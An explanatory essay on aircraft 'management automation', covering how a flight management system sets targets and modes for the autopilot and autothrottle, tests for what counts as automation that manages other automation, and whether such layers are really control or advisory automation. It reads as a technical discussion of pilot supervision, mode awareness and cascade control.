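# Automation that manages other automation, and how operators supervise it

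## How a flight management system directs an aircraft's other automation

Much automation controls a physical process directly, as when a thermostat switches a boiler or an autopilot moves an aircraft's control surfaces. Other automated systems give targets, settings or tasks to further automated systems, which do the physical work. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA report, called this management automation. His example was an airliner's flight management system (FMS), the set of computers that holds the flight plan, calculates the path and speeds, and sends targets to the autopilot and autothrottle.

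A flight management system (FMS), which airlines have used since the early 1980s, gives the pilot more to supervise. The pilot has at least two automated systems to watch, rather than just the autopilot, and can give instructions to either. If the aircraft does something unexpected, the cause may be the plan, the way the autopilot carries it out, or the connection between the two systems.

### From the autopilot to the flight management system

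Autopilots are much older than digital computers. Orville Wright won a prize in 1913 for flying hands-off with an automatic stabiliser. When Wiley Post flew alone around the world in 1933, a gyroscopic device steadied his aircraft in pitch (nose up or down), roll (the bank of the wings) and yaw (nose left or right). Later autopilots could also hold a compass heading and an altitude. From the late 1940s, they could follow signals from new radio beacons along a track or down towards a runway.

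Early autopilots could follow a radio track, but they turned abruptly near the beacon, where the track narrows. According to Billings, pilots who used this feature at all tended to return to heading control near a beacon to give passengers a smooth ride. Pilots were therefore already switching between more and less automatic ways of steering decades before the FMS.

By the 1970s, wide-body airliners such as the Boeing 747 had navigation units that could steer the autopilot from one point to the next, but these were still separate boxes. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) dates their integration to 1982, when the Boeing 767 combined horizontal and vertical navigation, thrust control, data storage and optimisation in one system. The autopilot could now take its targets from a computed plan for the whole flight, which also covered the engines. Boy (2020),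 in *Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years*, dates the integration of guidance and flight management to the mid-1980s and calls it the first real revolution in aircraft electronics. In his account, the pilot's job changed from controlling the trajectory to managing the systems that control it.

Billings's detailed example was the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, a long-haul airliner then entering service. Its FMS software had more than 1,400 modules. The navigation database held 32,500 points and the structure of the airways between them, and pilots could add up to 40 more points. Another database described the aircraft's drag, engines, and speed and altitude limits. These figures are for one aircraft type at the start of the 1990s, but the division between navigation data and aircraft data explains much about how an FMS works.

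### From the keyboard to the control surfaces

Before departure, the pilots enter the route. They do not have to type in every point because the database stores the airline's usual routes by number and the standard departure and arrival procedures by name. They also enter performance data, including the aircraft's weight and a cost index, a number that expresses how much the airline values time relative to fuel.

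The FMS determines the aircraft's position by combining data from inertial units, which sense its motion, with data from radio aids. It uses the position, the route, performance data and forecast winds to compute a path over the ground, an altitude profile, and a speed for each stage of the flight. It also computes the top of descent, the point where the aircraft should start descending from its cruising altitude.

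The FMS has to calculate the top of descent by working backward. FlyByWire Simulations' *Managed Modes* describes the method for the Airbus A320, though it is documentation from a flight-simulator project and so only a secondary account of the real aircraft. The calculation starts near the airport, at the point where the aircraft must begin slowing to land, and works back up to the cruising altitude. The planned descent begins with the engines at idle until the first altitude constraint, then follows straight segments from one constraint to the next. If the arrival procedure requires the aircraft to cross a certain point at 10,000 feet, for example, that requirement fixes where the idle descent must end, and the distance the aircraft covers at idle fixes where it must begin. A stronger tailwind carries the aircraft further over the ground during the descent, so the top of descent moves earlier.

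*Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), a circular for aircraft manufacturers from the FAA, the American regulator, assigns flight planning and the generation of path and speed profiles to the FMS. The resulting commands are carried out by the flight guidance system, the FAA's collective name for the autopilot, the automatic thrust control and the flight director (a display of steering cues for a pilot who flies by hand). The FMS steers the aircraft only while the flight guidance system is engaged in a suitable mode. The edition with the latest changes, the FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014), is listed as active in the agency's records, so this division is current.

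A mode is a setting of an automated system that determines how it responds to the same input. The division of labour between autopilot and autothrottle gives a good example. Airbus' *Optimum Use of Automation* (2022), a briefing note for flight crews whose text dates from 2004, describes two pairings:

- In a climb at constant thrust, or a descent at idle, the engines stay at a fixed setting and the autopilot holds the speed with the elevators, the surfaces that raise and lower the nose.
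- In cruise or on approach, the autothrottle holds the speed with the engines, which leaves the elevators free to hold an altitude or follow a path.

An aircraft that is slightly too slow will therefore lower its nose under the first pairing and add thrust under the second, even though the speed target is the same. A pilot who does not know which pairing is active cannot predict how the aircraft will correct its speed.

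The autopilot turns the planned track into bank angles and the planned profile into pitch, and moves the control surfaces through motors or electronic commands. Many newer airliners have another layer below the autopilot because they are fly-by-wire, meaning that the pilot's controls act on electronic devices and computers direct the hydraulic or electric actuators on the wings and tail. Billings points out that even the pilot's manual inputs in such an aircraft pass through a computer. A command entered on the FMS keyboard may therefore cross three levels of automation (flight management, autopilot and flight control) before it reaches the elevator. Sensor readings travel the other way and give each level the aircraft's actual speed, attitude and position.

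### Time scales

These levels form nested control loops. Each loop compares a measured value with a target and acts to reduce the difference, and each inner loop takes its target from the loop outside it. Following a scheme by the airline captain Etienne Tarnowski, Boy gives a rough time constant for four of them. A time constant measures how quickly a loop responds. In the simplest kind of loop, it is the time an error takes to shrink to about 37 per cent of its starting size.

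| Loop | What it regulates | Time constant |
|---|---|---|
| Flight control | Motion about the centre of gravity, one parameter at a time | About 0.5 seconds |
| Guidance | Several parameters together, through the autopilot's higher modes | About 15 seconds |
| Navigation | Progress along the flight plan, through the FMS | About 1 minute |
| Air traffic management | The aircraft's place among other traffic | About 10 minutes |

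The top layer of the stack works on a timescale 1,200 times longer than the bottom layer's, and the stack depends on this difference. While the autopilot corrects for a gust, the target it receives from the layer above stays practically constant, and the FMS can do its slower calculations without dealing with the gust.

The boundaries between the loops are less firm than they appear in the table. Boy gives speed and heading as examples of what the fastest loop regulates, but half a second suits holding an attitude much better than turning to a new heading. Billings divides the loops inside the aircraft differently, with attitude in the inner loop, heading and altitude in the intermediate one, and flight management in the outer one. He treats air traffic control as an outside input, like the weather and the airline's instructions. In both schemes, the pilot has to act less often with each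 loop further out, and Billings adds that each also brings more displays and more information to keep track of.

### Where the pilot meets these layers

Pilots cannot see the loops. They have a keyboard, a panel and a line of text, each in a different part of the cockpit.

The flight management system has a keyboard and a small screen, which together make up the control and display unit on the console between the pilots. On the MD-11, the screen had room for 14 lines of text, with six selection keys down each side, and the pilot reached its 50 pages through a branching menu. A typed entry first appears in a line at the bottom of the screen, and the pilot presses a key to move it into place. The computer rejects invalid entries, and in the systems Billings studied it gave no reason.

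When a pilot types in a new route, it appears on the map display as a white line. The aircraft will follow it only after the pilot presses the Execute button, which turns the line magenta. The National Research Council counts this among the great safety features of the FMS. Many airlines also require the other pilot to review the entry before anyone executes it. The council says, without giving figures, that crews seldom did this review because it meant leaning across the console to see the other screen.

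The mode control panel sits at the top center of the instrument panel, where either pilot can reach it without looking far down. It has knobs for setting targets such as speed, heading and altitude, and buttons that engage autopilot and autothrottle modes. Airbus calls its version the flight control unit. It describes this panel as the main interface for immediate guidance, and the keyboard unit as the main interface for the current and later phases of the flight.

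The crew can use the panel to fly without taking targets from the FMS. Airbus calls this selected guidance, and uses the term managed guidance when the aircraft follows the path, speeds and altitudes that the FMS computes from the flight plan. The autopilot moves the controls in both cases. On the A320, according to FlyByWire Simulations' *Flight Guidance in the A320*, pushing in the heading knob lets the FMS direct the steering, provided that a valid flight plan exists.

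Suppose a controller tells the crew to turn left to a heading of 240 degrees, away from the planned route. The pilot sets 240 on the panel and engages the heading mode. The FMS no longer steers, but it still holds the flight plan and the next point in it. Airbus instructs crews in this situation to check that the plan keeps advancing correctly from point to point. If it does not, the FMS will have the wrong next point when the crew wants to return steering to it, for instance after an abandoned landing. Operators can therefore need to monitor a managing system even when it is not in use.

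The autopilot can also follow both kinds of guidance at once, as when a crew leaves the lateral path to the FMS and sets the vertical speed on the panel. In some aircraft that Billings described as new, a target set on the panel could temporarily override the FMS or become part of the flight plan itself, which gave pilots more possible interactions between modes to keep in mind. For instrument approaches without a precision landing beam, Airbus' *Safely Flying Non-Precision Instrument Approaches* recommends managed modes but describes selected modes as useful after equipment failures.

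The flight mode annunciator is a strip of text on the primary flight display, the screen directly in front of each pilot that also shows attitude, speed and altitude. It names the modes that are engaged (active) and those that are armed, meaning that they will take over once some condition holds, such as the aircraft reaching the beam of a landing aid. The FAA wants engaged and armed modes to appear in different places and colours, and a newly engaged mode to stand out for a short time, perhaps ten seconds, with a box or flashing. It does not accept the position of a switch as the only indication of a mode. This is sensible, since a switch shows what the pilot selected, and some modes change without any command from the pilot at that moment.

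### What the pilot does as a supervisor

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control, in which a person directs and watches an automatic system that does the continuous controlling. Sheridan, in *Automation*, divides it into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. A flight crew does all of these. They plan a route and program it into the FMS. In flight, they compare the annunciator and the instruments with what they expected to see. If the readings differ from what they expected, they have to find out why, and they may take over some or all of the flying. Afterwards, they know more about the system.

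Sheridan's list was written for automation in general, including in factories, hospitals and aircraft, and it applies equally to an autopilot on its own. It does not specify which layer of automation the supervisor is programming, watching or taking over from. This matters for an FMS because a pilot may intervene by changing the flight plan, setting a target on the panel, or disconnecting the autopilot and flying by hand.

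Good supervision depends on situational awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and predicting what comes next. For a crew flying a descent, this covers the terrain, weather, other traffic, fuel, and the state of their own aircraft. Mode awareness is the part that concerns the automation. It means knowing which modes are active, what they are doing, and what will change them. Airbus expresses a similar idea as questions for the pilot, such as which mode is engaged now and which is armed to fly next.

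Crews sometimes lose track of which mode the automation is in. Airbus cites Flight Safety Foundation data from 1998–1999 in which errors in using the automatic flight system, together with a lack of awareness of its modes, were causal factors in more than 20 per cent of approach-and-landing accidents. The figure is old, and it combines wrong entries with misread modes, so it does not show the share of either. A document from EASA, the European aviation regulator, includes findings from a human factors team that also listed mode awareness among its concerns. The studies the team drew on found the problem across aircraft types, manufacturers, operators and regions.

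A pilot who reads the annunciator correctly still has to check the flight plan on the map and the pages of the keyboard unit. The annunciator can show that the autopilot is following the FMS's lateral path, but not whether that path leads to the right place.

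## What counts as automation that manages other automation

The flight management system (FMS) is the standard example of management automation, but one example isn't enough to show where the category ends. An FMS also works out the aircraft's position, supplies a map and tests itself, and other equipment on airliners seems to manage something too. Billings built the category on an existing classification, so it helps to start with what he took from it and what he added.

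### Three categories of aircraft automation

The classification came from Delmar Fadden of Boeing. In it, control automation helps a pilot guide the aircraft through its manoeuvres, or does so for the pilot. Billings's NASA report puts the autopilot in this category, along with the devices that run the fuel, hydraulic, electrical and pressurisation systems. Information automation gives pilots information about the aircraft's state, location and surroundings. It covers displays, navigation equipment and digital communication with the ground.

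Billings then writes that a third category "can be added", which he proposes calling management automation. His wording indicates that this category is his own addition, though later accounts sometimes credit him with all three. In his description, the pilot sets goals for the flight, and management automation directs control automation to meet them and information automation to keep the pilot informed of progress.

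Billings also describes the category more loosely, as automation that gives the pilot strategic as well as tactical control over the flight. This is hard to use as a definition. He says that a pilot who engages an autopilot becomes a manager instead of a controller, so the pilot's role does not separate an FMS from an autopilot. The description is also too broad. By 1991, airlines had ground computers that produced flight plans based on cost and suggested diversions when weather closed an airport. Those computers supported strategic decisions as much as any FMS does, but they did not direct an autopilot.

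Management automation gives targets, modes or tasks to other automation rather than acting directly on the process. The system that gives them is the managing layer, and the system that receives them and acts on the process is the executing layer.

The idea is older than the name. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019), a survey of definitions and research, quotes a 1956 definition by Warren that included the "use of machines to control machines". That phrase is too broad to define management automation, because it also covers a thermostat that switches a boiler. In management automation, the machine being controlled must itself be automated.

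### Three tests

The definition can be broken into three questions about any output of an automated system.

A system passes the receiver test if its output goes to other automation. The receiver must be able to pursue a target or carry out a task without a person doing the work. A valve that opens when it gets a signal does not qualify, and neither does a screen.

The target test is whether the output sets a goal, mode or task, or the position of an actuator (a motor, valve or control surface). One can apply it by imagining that the messages stop. An autopilot given a heading of 240 degrees can hold it for an hour without another message, while a motor commanded to move the elevator by two degrees will leave it there, wherever the aircraft goes as a result.

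The switch-off test is whether the system would still affect the process by itself if the executing layer were off. A managing output would not. The words "by itself" are needed because a person can always read a display and act on it.

A heating timer that lowers a thermostat's set temperature at night passes all three tests. Its output goes to the thermostat, the output is a target, and the timer has no effect on the house when the thermostat is off. A timer that cuts the power to an electric heater fails them because it acts on the heater directly and works just as well without a thermostat.

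The tests apply to pairs of systems, so the same system can receive instructions in one pair and give them in another. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the autopilot takes targets from the FMS and sends its own commands to the flight control computers. In relation to those computers, the autopilot passes the receiver test and the switch-off test, but the target test counts against it because it has to keep renewing its commands. If the commands stopped, the computers would have no heading or altitude to return to. The distinction is a matter of degree, though. Billings notes that some newer flight control systems trim the aircraft continuously without the pilot's help, so they pursue a modest goal of their own.

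### The flight management system, function by function

Billings lists eight functions for the software in the MD-11's flight management computer. Two of them, handling data traffic and running the computer itself, are housekeeping. The table lists the other six, and its last two columns show the results of applying the tests to each.

| Function | Output | Main receiver | Management? |
|---|---|---|---|
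| Performance | Trajectory, and targets for guidance and control | Autopilot and autothrottle | Yes |
| Guidance | Steering commands that correct errors from the path | Autopilot | Borderline |
| Navigation | Position, velocity and wind; radio tuning | Other FMS functions; radios | No |
| Instrument system | Map and situation data | Pilots' screens | No |
| Control and display unit | Flight plan built from keystrokes | Other FMS functions | No |
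| Built-in test | Results of self-tests | Stored records | No |

Only the performance function clearly qualifies as automation that manages other automation. When the autopilot and autothrottle are off, its speeds and altitudes affect the flight only if a pilot follows them by hand.

The FMS's guidance function is a borderline case because its commands may be bank angles, which it has to recalculate continually. If the autopilot stopped receiving new ones, it would hold the last bank angle and fly in a circle. When the FMS sends bank angles, it works much like a control loop, even though its output passes through the autopilot.

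The navigation function tunes the radio aids that the FMS needs whether or not any autopilot is on, so it fails the switch-off test. Sending map data to a screen doesn't count either, because it doesn't give another system a target. Billings did include the direction of information automation in his category, and an FMS that switched the map from one display mode to another would come closer to qualifying.

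Calling the FMS "management automation" therefore describes only one of its eight functions, though it is the one that changed the pilot's job. Systems that only manage other automation, such as the heating timer, are rare. It makes more sense to ask whether each output manages other automation than to classify the whole system.

A new connection can also turn a system into a managing layer, even if what the system computes stays the same. Billings expected air traffic control to send clearances to aircraft by data link, and the flight management computer to act on them once the pilots had consented. A ground computer that sent these clearances would give targets to the flight management computer, which would give targets to the autopilot. If a controller instead read the same clearance over the radio and a pilot typed it in, the ground computer would not be managing the aircraft's automation.

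### Coupled systems and collision avoidance

An autothrottle and the autopilot it is coupled to have to coordinate, although they seem at first to be equals. For example, when the aircraft levels off after a climb, the autothrottle takes over speed control from the autopilot.

In a design where a change in the autopilot's mode triggers a change in the autothrottle's, the signal between them passes the receiver, target and switch-off tests. It passes the switch-off test because it does nothing when the autothrottle is off. The autopilot as a whole fails that test because it keeps moving the elevators even then, so it is control automation with a small managing function. If engineers instead put the coordination into separate logic that only selected modes for the two systems, that logic would be purely management automation.

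The autothrottle may also have automation below it. The earliest autothrottles on jets controlled only the flow of fuel, according to Billings, and digital engine controllers later made engine control more precise. An autothrottle that sends such a controller one thrust setting for a long climb passes all three tests, though few pilots would call it a manager. Applied strictly, the tests include some layers that are too simple to cause an operator problems.

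The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) detects nearby aircraft and warns the pilots of a threat. In the aircraft Billings described, it gave visual and spoken warnings but could not perform the avoiding manoeuvre. It was therefore advisory automation, which recommends an action that a person may take or refuse.

Suppose designers connect the system to the autopilot, so that it sends a rate of climb and the autopilot flies it. That output now sets a target for other automation, and it does not affect the aircraft's path when the autopilot is off. The pilots still receive the warnings and can fly the manoeuvre themselves. One calculation can therefore produce both an advisory output and a managing one, even when both recommend the same rate of climb. Whether such overlaps mean that the whole category reduces to control or advice is a separate question.

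### The MD-11's system controllers

The MD-11 has another set of computers that an observer might well call managers. *Automated control of aircraft utility subsystems on the MD-11* (Bell and Courtwright, 1992) describes aircraft system controllers that do most of what the second officer did on the older DC-10. These controllers allowed the MD-11 to fly with two crew members instead of three.

The controllers monitor systems such as fuel, air, electrical power and hydraulics. After most malfunctions, they reconfigure the affected system without waiting for the crew. Oldale's *Douglas Flight Deck Design Philosophy*, a manufacturer's account of the aircraft, gives the example of a generator bus fault. On the DC-10, this fault produced ten annunciations, and the crew had to combine three of them to find the cause and then carry out 13 to 16 steps. The MD-11 shows a single message that names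 the fault, and the crew has no steps to carry out in automatic mode. Douglas left irreversible actions to the crew, including shutting down an engine, dumping fuel and discharging a fire extinguisher.

Replacing a person who managed systems does not make the controllers management automation, as the hydraulic controller shows. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Supporting technical information A98H0003*, from the investigation of an MD-11 crash, describes its logic. The aircraft has three hydraulic systems, which normally run at 2,800 to 3,200 pounds per square inch. Two transfer pumps can pass power between the systems without passing fluid. In the landing configuration, the controller turns on both transfer pumps if any engine's speed falls below 45 per cent. It also opens the valves of the relevant pump if a system's pressure drops below 2,400 pounds per square inch.

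These outputs start and stop pumps and open and close valves. The hydraulic controller fails the receiver test and the target test, and there is no executing layer to switch off. Billings likewise discusses these controllers under control automation. This classification depends on treating a pump as plain equipment. If the pump had its own regulator and the controller chose the pressure for it to hold, the controller would be giving a target to a very simple piece of automation.

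The hydraulic controller has modes of its own, however. In the cruise configuration, it does not turn on the transfer pumps when an engine is lost. It also falls back to the setting for retracted flaps if it loses the flap data. In the crash that the Transportation Safety Board of Canada investigated, one engine had shut down and the flaps were extended, so the controller should have opened the valves of at least one transfer pump, but the investigators found the valves of both pumps closed. They considered three explanations: a loss of data that put the controller into its cruise configuration, a loss of power to the valves, and a loss of the engine-speed signal. They concluded that the reduced pressure would have had little or no effect on control of the aircraft. Still, a system that manages no other automation can have an indirect mode change, which is one that the automation makes without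 a command from the operator at that moment.

### Adaptive automation

Adaptive automation is a harder case, because its output concerns when other automation is on. Morrison (1993), in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, a US Navy report, defines it as an approach in which either the person or the machine can control a task, and the machine has some autonomy to change that arrangement. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, describe four things that could trigger a change:

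- a critical event in the mission
- a measurement of the pilot's mental workload
- physiological signals from the pilot
- a model of the pilot's performance

In the Navy programme's experiments, people had to track a target, monitor a system and manage a resource all at once. The researchers automated one task for a time and then returned it to manual control. A separate program that measured workload and switched on automatic tracking when workload got too high would pass all three tests. Its output would go to the tracking automation. It would change that automation's mode, though switching a system on is about the simplest mode change there is. And it could do nothing if no automatic tracking were available.

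Some forms of adaptive automation do not count as automation that manages automation. Morrison distinguishes between shifting a whole task to the machine, shifting part of it, and transforming the task while the pilot keeps it, for example by changing from manual to voice control. In a transformation, the pilot still does the job, though with different demands, so the adaptive system has no other automation to manage.

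Adaptive automation may also turn itself on, with no separate program to do the switching. Billings describes a similar but older device, the automatic feathering system on propeller aircraft. Once armed, it senses a loss of thrust and turns the failed engine's blades edge-on to reduce drag, without asking the pilot. It would be odd to call this system a manager, because it starts itself but directs nothing else.

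Adaptive automation has a managing function when one component switches another on or off, or changes its mode. Its purpose still differs from that of the FMS, which gives the autopilot targets that advance the flight. An adaptive system may switch the autopilot on to keep the pilot's workload at a suitable level, in which case the autopilot takes over from the pilot but the flight path can stay the same.

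A system that manages other automation still counts as doing so if designers add a consent step, because its output reaches the other automation once the pilot agrees. Parasuraman and colleagues report a common argument that pilots should approve the level of automation. The Pilot's Associate, a programme to develop adaptive aids for combat pilots, made an exception to this approval for situations where failure to act would have immediate and dire consequences.

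### Complexity, authority, redundancy and monitoring

Management automation is easy to confuse with complex automation, partly because the FMS is both. Billings says that aircraft of his time could contain well over 100 computers and microprocessors, but that count does not show how many of them gave targets to others. The Airbus A320's flight control system, which reshapes the pilot's inputs and limits bank and pitch, is far more complex than a heating timer, but its job is to move control surfaces. Gawron quotes a later warning by Billings that more complex software is harder to verify under all operating conditions, a problem that also affects software that manages no other automation. A comparison of an FMS with a basic autopilot therefore has to separate the effect of the extra management layer from the effect of the extra software.

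An automated system's level of authority also doesn't determine whether it manages other automation. Researchers often rank automation by how much it does without human approval. On the ten-level scale of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, which Gawron reproduces, automation at the lowest level offers no help, and at the highest level it acts while ignoring the human. The MD-11's system controllers rank fairly high because they generally act first and inform the crew afterwards, but they manage no other automation. Billings reports that the A320 will not start a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot takes an enabling action. At that moment, the flight management system (FMS) has less authority than the MD-11's hydraulic controller, but it still manages other automation.

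Redundancy means having spare units for the same job. The MD-11 has two flight management computers, one called the master, and both must confirm an entry before the system accepts it. The two hold the same plan and do the same work, so the master is not a managing layer over the other computer. Each of the MD-11's system controllers also has two automatic channels, and Oldale explains that the controller selects the alternate channel if the first one fails. The alternate channel takes over the same job, so the change sets no new target or mode. If both channels fail, the controller puts the aircraft into a safe condition and reverts to manual operation. This changes the crew's task, but it is a reversion, meaning a drop to a lower level of automation, and does not require a managing layer.

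Automated monitoring fails the receiver test if its output goes only to people. A ground proximity warning system alerts the pilots to terrain, and a configuration warning sounds if they try to take off with the aircraft set up wrongly. Neither sends anything to the autopilot. A monitor would pass the test if it also acted on other automation, for instance by switching an autopilot out of a descent mode when the aircraft got too low. Only that output would count as management, and any warning that sounded with it would still be information for the crew.

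## Whether it is a special case of control or advisory automation

A control engineer could accept the three tests for management automation and still see no need for the category, because an FMS that gives targets to an autopilot looks like an ordinary controller that controls another controller. One could also argue that the FMS is advisory automation, since the flight director shows a pilot the same FMS guidance as advice. If either argument is right, research on autopilots or on decision aids already covers the FMS, and management automation needs no separate study.

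### The argument from control

Control automation measures the state of something, compares it with a goal, and acts to reduce the difference. The thing it controls need not be physical. An FMS measures where the aircraft is, compares this with the flight plan, and changes the autopilot's targets to reduce the difference. On this view, the FMS is control automation that controls the autopilot.

One might reply that an FMS plans, while a thermostat only reacts. But control engineering has long included planning. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a report on air traffic control, lists four forms of automation from a control engineer's perspective:

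- open-loop control, which runs through fixed actions without correcting itself
- classic feedback control, which acts on the difference between a setting and a measurement
- optimal control, which uses a computer model of the process to predict its state and find the best input under a stated trade-off
- adaptive control, which changes the structure of the controller to suit the circumstances

The FMS's descent calculation closely resembles optimal control, since it uses a model of the aircraft and a cost index that trades time against fuel. A system that switches an autopilot between modes resembles an adaptive controller. So neither planning nor mode selection is a reason to place the FMS outside control engineering.

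The heating timer from the earlier tests is harder to fit to this argument, because it never measures the temperature of the house and has nothing to compare with a goal. Calling it open-loop control would extend "control" to any machine that follows a fixed sequence, and calling management automation a kind of control would then mean very little. The argument works better when applied to both layers together.

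### Two layers written as one controller

Two equations describe the layers:

u = C₁(x, r₁)

r₁ = C₂(x, m₁, r₂)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| x | Measured state of the process | Position, altitude, speed, attitude |
| u | Action on the process | Movement of the elevator |
| r₁ | Target for the executing layer | A climb of 1,000 feet per minute |
| m₁ | Mode that the executing layer reports | Vertical speed mode |
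| r₂ | The operator's goal | A flight plan with an altitude of 10,000 feet |
| C₁ | Rule by which the executing layer computes its action | The autopilot's control law |
| C₂ | Rule by which the managing layer computes the target | The FMS's guidance calculation |

Substituting the second equation into the first gives:

u = C₁(x, C₂(x, m₁, r₂))

The target r₁ no longer appears, leaving a single rule that produces an action from the state of the aircraft, the mode and the operator's goal r₂. The mode comes from inside the pair, so the operator supplies only r₂. The two layers therefore form one controller from r₂ to the action u. The same is true of the heating timer and the thermostat, which together control the temperature even though the timer's C₂ uses the time of day instead of x.

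As a simplified example, suppose an aircraft is at 9,000 feet and its plan requires 10,000. The managing layer commands a climb rate, in feet per minute, equal to the number of feet left to climb, so the commanded rate starts at 1,000 and falls to 500 by the time the aircraft reaches 9,500 feet. The executing layer raises or lowers the nose to achieve each rate. An observer who could see only the flight plan and the elevator could not tell this arrangement from a single altitude controller.

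The equations for autopilots point the same way. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, describe the behaviour that an autopilot should produce with a reference model:

dxₘ/dt = Aₘxₘ + Bₘr₀

Here xₘ is the aircraft's desired state, r₀ is the target, and the matrices Aₘ and Bₘ determine how the desired state responds to the target. The autopilot acts to bring the error, x − xₘ, to zero. The equation is the same whether r₀ came from a pilot or a computer.

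That last point can also count against the argument. A pilot who reads the instruments and sets climb rates on the panel takes the place of C₂, and the same substitution turns the pilot and the autopilot into one controller. Yet nobody concludes that pilots and autopilots need no separate study. An analyst can always treat two connected things as one system, but that doesn't settle whether the distinction between them matters.

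### Cascade control

Control engineers call nested loops like these cascade control, and use them because the inner loop can correct many disturbances early. If a gust changes the climb rate, the inner loop restores the rate before the altitude has changed much. A single loop that measured only altitude would not respond until an altitude error had built up.

The inner loop has to be faster than the outer one, and the climbing aircraft shows why. Let τ₁ be the time constant with which the autopilot achieves a commanded climb rate. Let τ₂ be the time constant with which the altitude error would shrink if the autopilot achieved each rate instantly, which is one minute in the example. If h is the altitude and h* the planned altitude, the two loops together obey this equation:

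τ₁τ₂ d²h/dt² + τ₂ dh/dt + h = h*

How a system like this settles depends on its damping ratio, ½√(τ₂/τ₁). The aircraft reaches its altitude without overshooting if this ratio is at least 1, so τ₂ must be at least four times τ₁. If the two time constants are equal, an aircraft that starts level overshoots by about 16 per cent of the original error, or 160 feet in a 1,000-foot climb. If the inner loop is four times slower than the outer one, the overshoot is about 44 per cent.

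The aircraft overshoots because a slow inner loop is still producing the steeper climb commanded several seconds earlier when the outer loop commands a gentler one, so the aircraft is still climbing when it reaches 10,000 feet. Delays in real sensors and actuators, which the equation leaves out, worsen the oscillation and can make the aircraft unstable.

Boy's rough time constants were 15 seconds for guidance and one minute for navigation, a ratio of four, which is exactly the limit. This is probably a coincidence, since real guidance calculations are more elaborate than the example. The ratio between guidance and flight control is well above the limit, at 15 seconds to half a second, or 30. Designers can work with a smaller separation if they include the inner loop's delay in the outer loop's calculation. With a large separation, they can skip this and design each layer as though the one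 below it followed targets immediately.

Cascade control is a good model for numerical targets like climb rates and headings. It is less helpful when the managing layer changes a mode, because a mode change happens all at once, with no error that shrinks over time. Walter's *Flight Management Systems* treats automatic transitions between phases of flight separately from guidance. An engineer who has shown that the loops are stable within each mode still has to check what happens when the system switches between them.

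### The argument from advice

According to Billings, precise flying was much easier with the flight director's steering cues than with the raw navigation signals, which appeared around the edge of the same instrument. The pilot moves the controls until the aircraft's attitude matches the commands on the display.

The flight director's commands may follow a path from the FMS. If the pilot follows them by hand, the FMS's guidance is advice. If the pilot engages the autopilot, the same guidance becomes part of a control system, even though the FMS's calculation may not change. On the ten-level scale of automation, which the National Research Council also reproduces, engaging the autopilot moves the computer from suggesting one action (level 4) to carrying it out, either with the human's approval (level 5) or with less human involvement. One could therefore argue that the FMS only produces recommendations,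 and that management automation is advisory automation whose advice goes to a machine.

This argument leaves out the part of advice that depends on the recipient. When a pilot flies by hand, the equation for the action becomes:

u = H(x, y, r₁)

H is the pilot's response, and y is everything else the pilot takes into account, such as a radio call, the view through the window, or a doubt about the flight plan. The autopilot's rule, C₁, has no y. An autopilot may reject a speed target above a fixed limit, but it cannot reject one because a controller has just mentioned slower traffic ahead, as a pilot could when turning down advice.

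A pilot can also follow advisory automation without checking its advice against other information. Billings describes an accident in which a Delta Air Lines DC-9 hit a sea wall short of the runway at Boston while approaching in very poor visibility. The crew are believed to have followed the flight director, which was not in its approach mode, without adequately checking the signals from the landing aids. The flight director was advisory because it could not move the control surfaces. But when a crew follows such a system without checking it, they do the same job as an executing layer, and the system comes close to being a controller.

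Both kinds of output can also occur together. Billings mentions that a pilot may control thrust by hand while the autopilot flies the aircraft. If the FMS is supplying both a path and a speed, the path is a target for the autopilot and the speed is advice to the pilot. Neither label therefore fits the FMS as a whole, even at a single moment. The advisory argument fails for the path because the autopilot follows it without a person deciding whether to accept it.

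### The four-stage model

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offer a way to decide which functions of a system to automate and how far. They divide functions into information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation, each of which can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. The model separates advice from control well, so it is a useful check on both arguments.

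| Stage | FMS | Autopilot following the FMS | Pilot following the flight director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Collects position, wind and fuel data | Measures attitude, speed and altitude | Reads the display, other instruments and the view outside |
| Information analysis | Predicts the path and compares it with the plan | Calculates the difference from its targets | Compares the display with other information |
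| Decision and action selection | Selects tracks, speeds and altitudes | Selects bank and pitch | Decides whether to follow the display |
| Action implementation | Sends targets | Moves the control surfaces | Moves the controls |

An FMS and autopilot rated as one system would score high at all four stages, which makes the system control automation. When the pilot hand-flies with the flight director, the earlier stages are still mostly automated, but the pilot carries out the last one, so the automation is advisory.

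The ratings do not show how many automated layers there are. An autopilot with a built-in flight plan would score the same as an FMS and a separate autopilot. In the table, the FMS's last stage gives the autopilot information, so the FMS's sequence of stages leads directly into the autopilot's. Designers could rate each layer separately, but the model has no term for the link between them. This is hardly a defect in a model built to divide work between people and machines, but it means the model cannot be used to determine whether the link deserves attention.

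The National Research Council's definition of automation, a device or system that accomplishes a function previously carried out by a human operator, gives a better reason to separate the layers. An autopilot took over moving the controls. A flight management system (FMS) took over much of the work of choosing targets and setting them on the autopilot, which in Sheridan's terms is part of the supervisor's planning and programming. The two systems therefore replaced different kinds of human work, even if they use the same mathematics.

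### How well the control argument holds up

The two-layer formula assumes that an executing layer always responds to the same state and target in the same way. It doesn't, as the pairings of autopilot and autothrottle showed. A more accurate version includes the mode, along with a rule for how the mode changes:

u = C₁(x, r₁, m₁)

m₁′ = M(x, r₁, m₁, p)

Here m₁′ is the next mode, M is the rule that determines it, and p is what the pilot sets on the panel. The layers still form a single controller, but it now has a memory. Two aircraft with the same flight plan, position and speed can behave differently because of something that happened earlier in one of the flights. Many single controllers also have a memory, so this objection does not refute the control argument, but it does show that the operator's goal and the state of the aircraft are not enough to predict what the automation will do.

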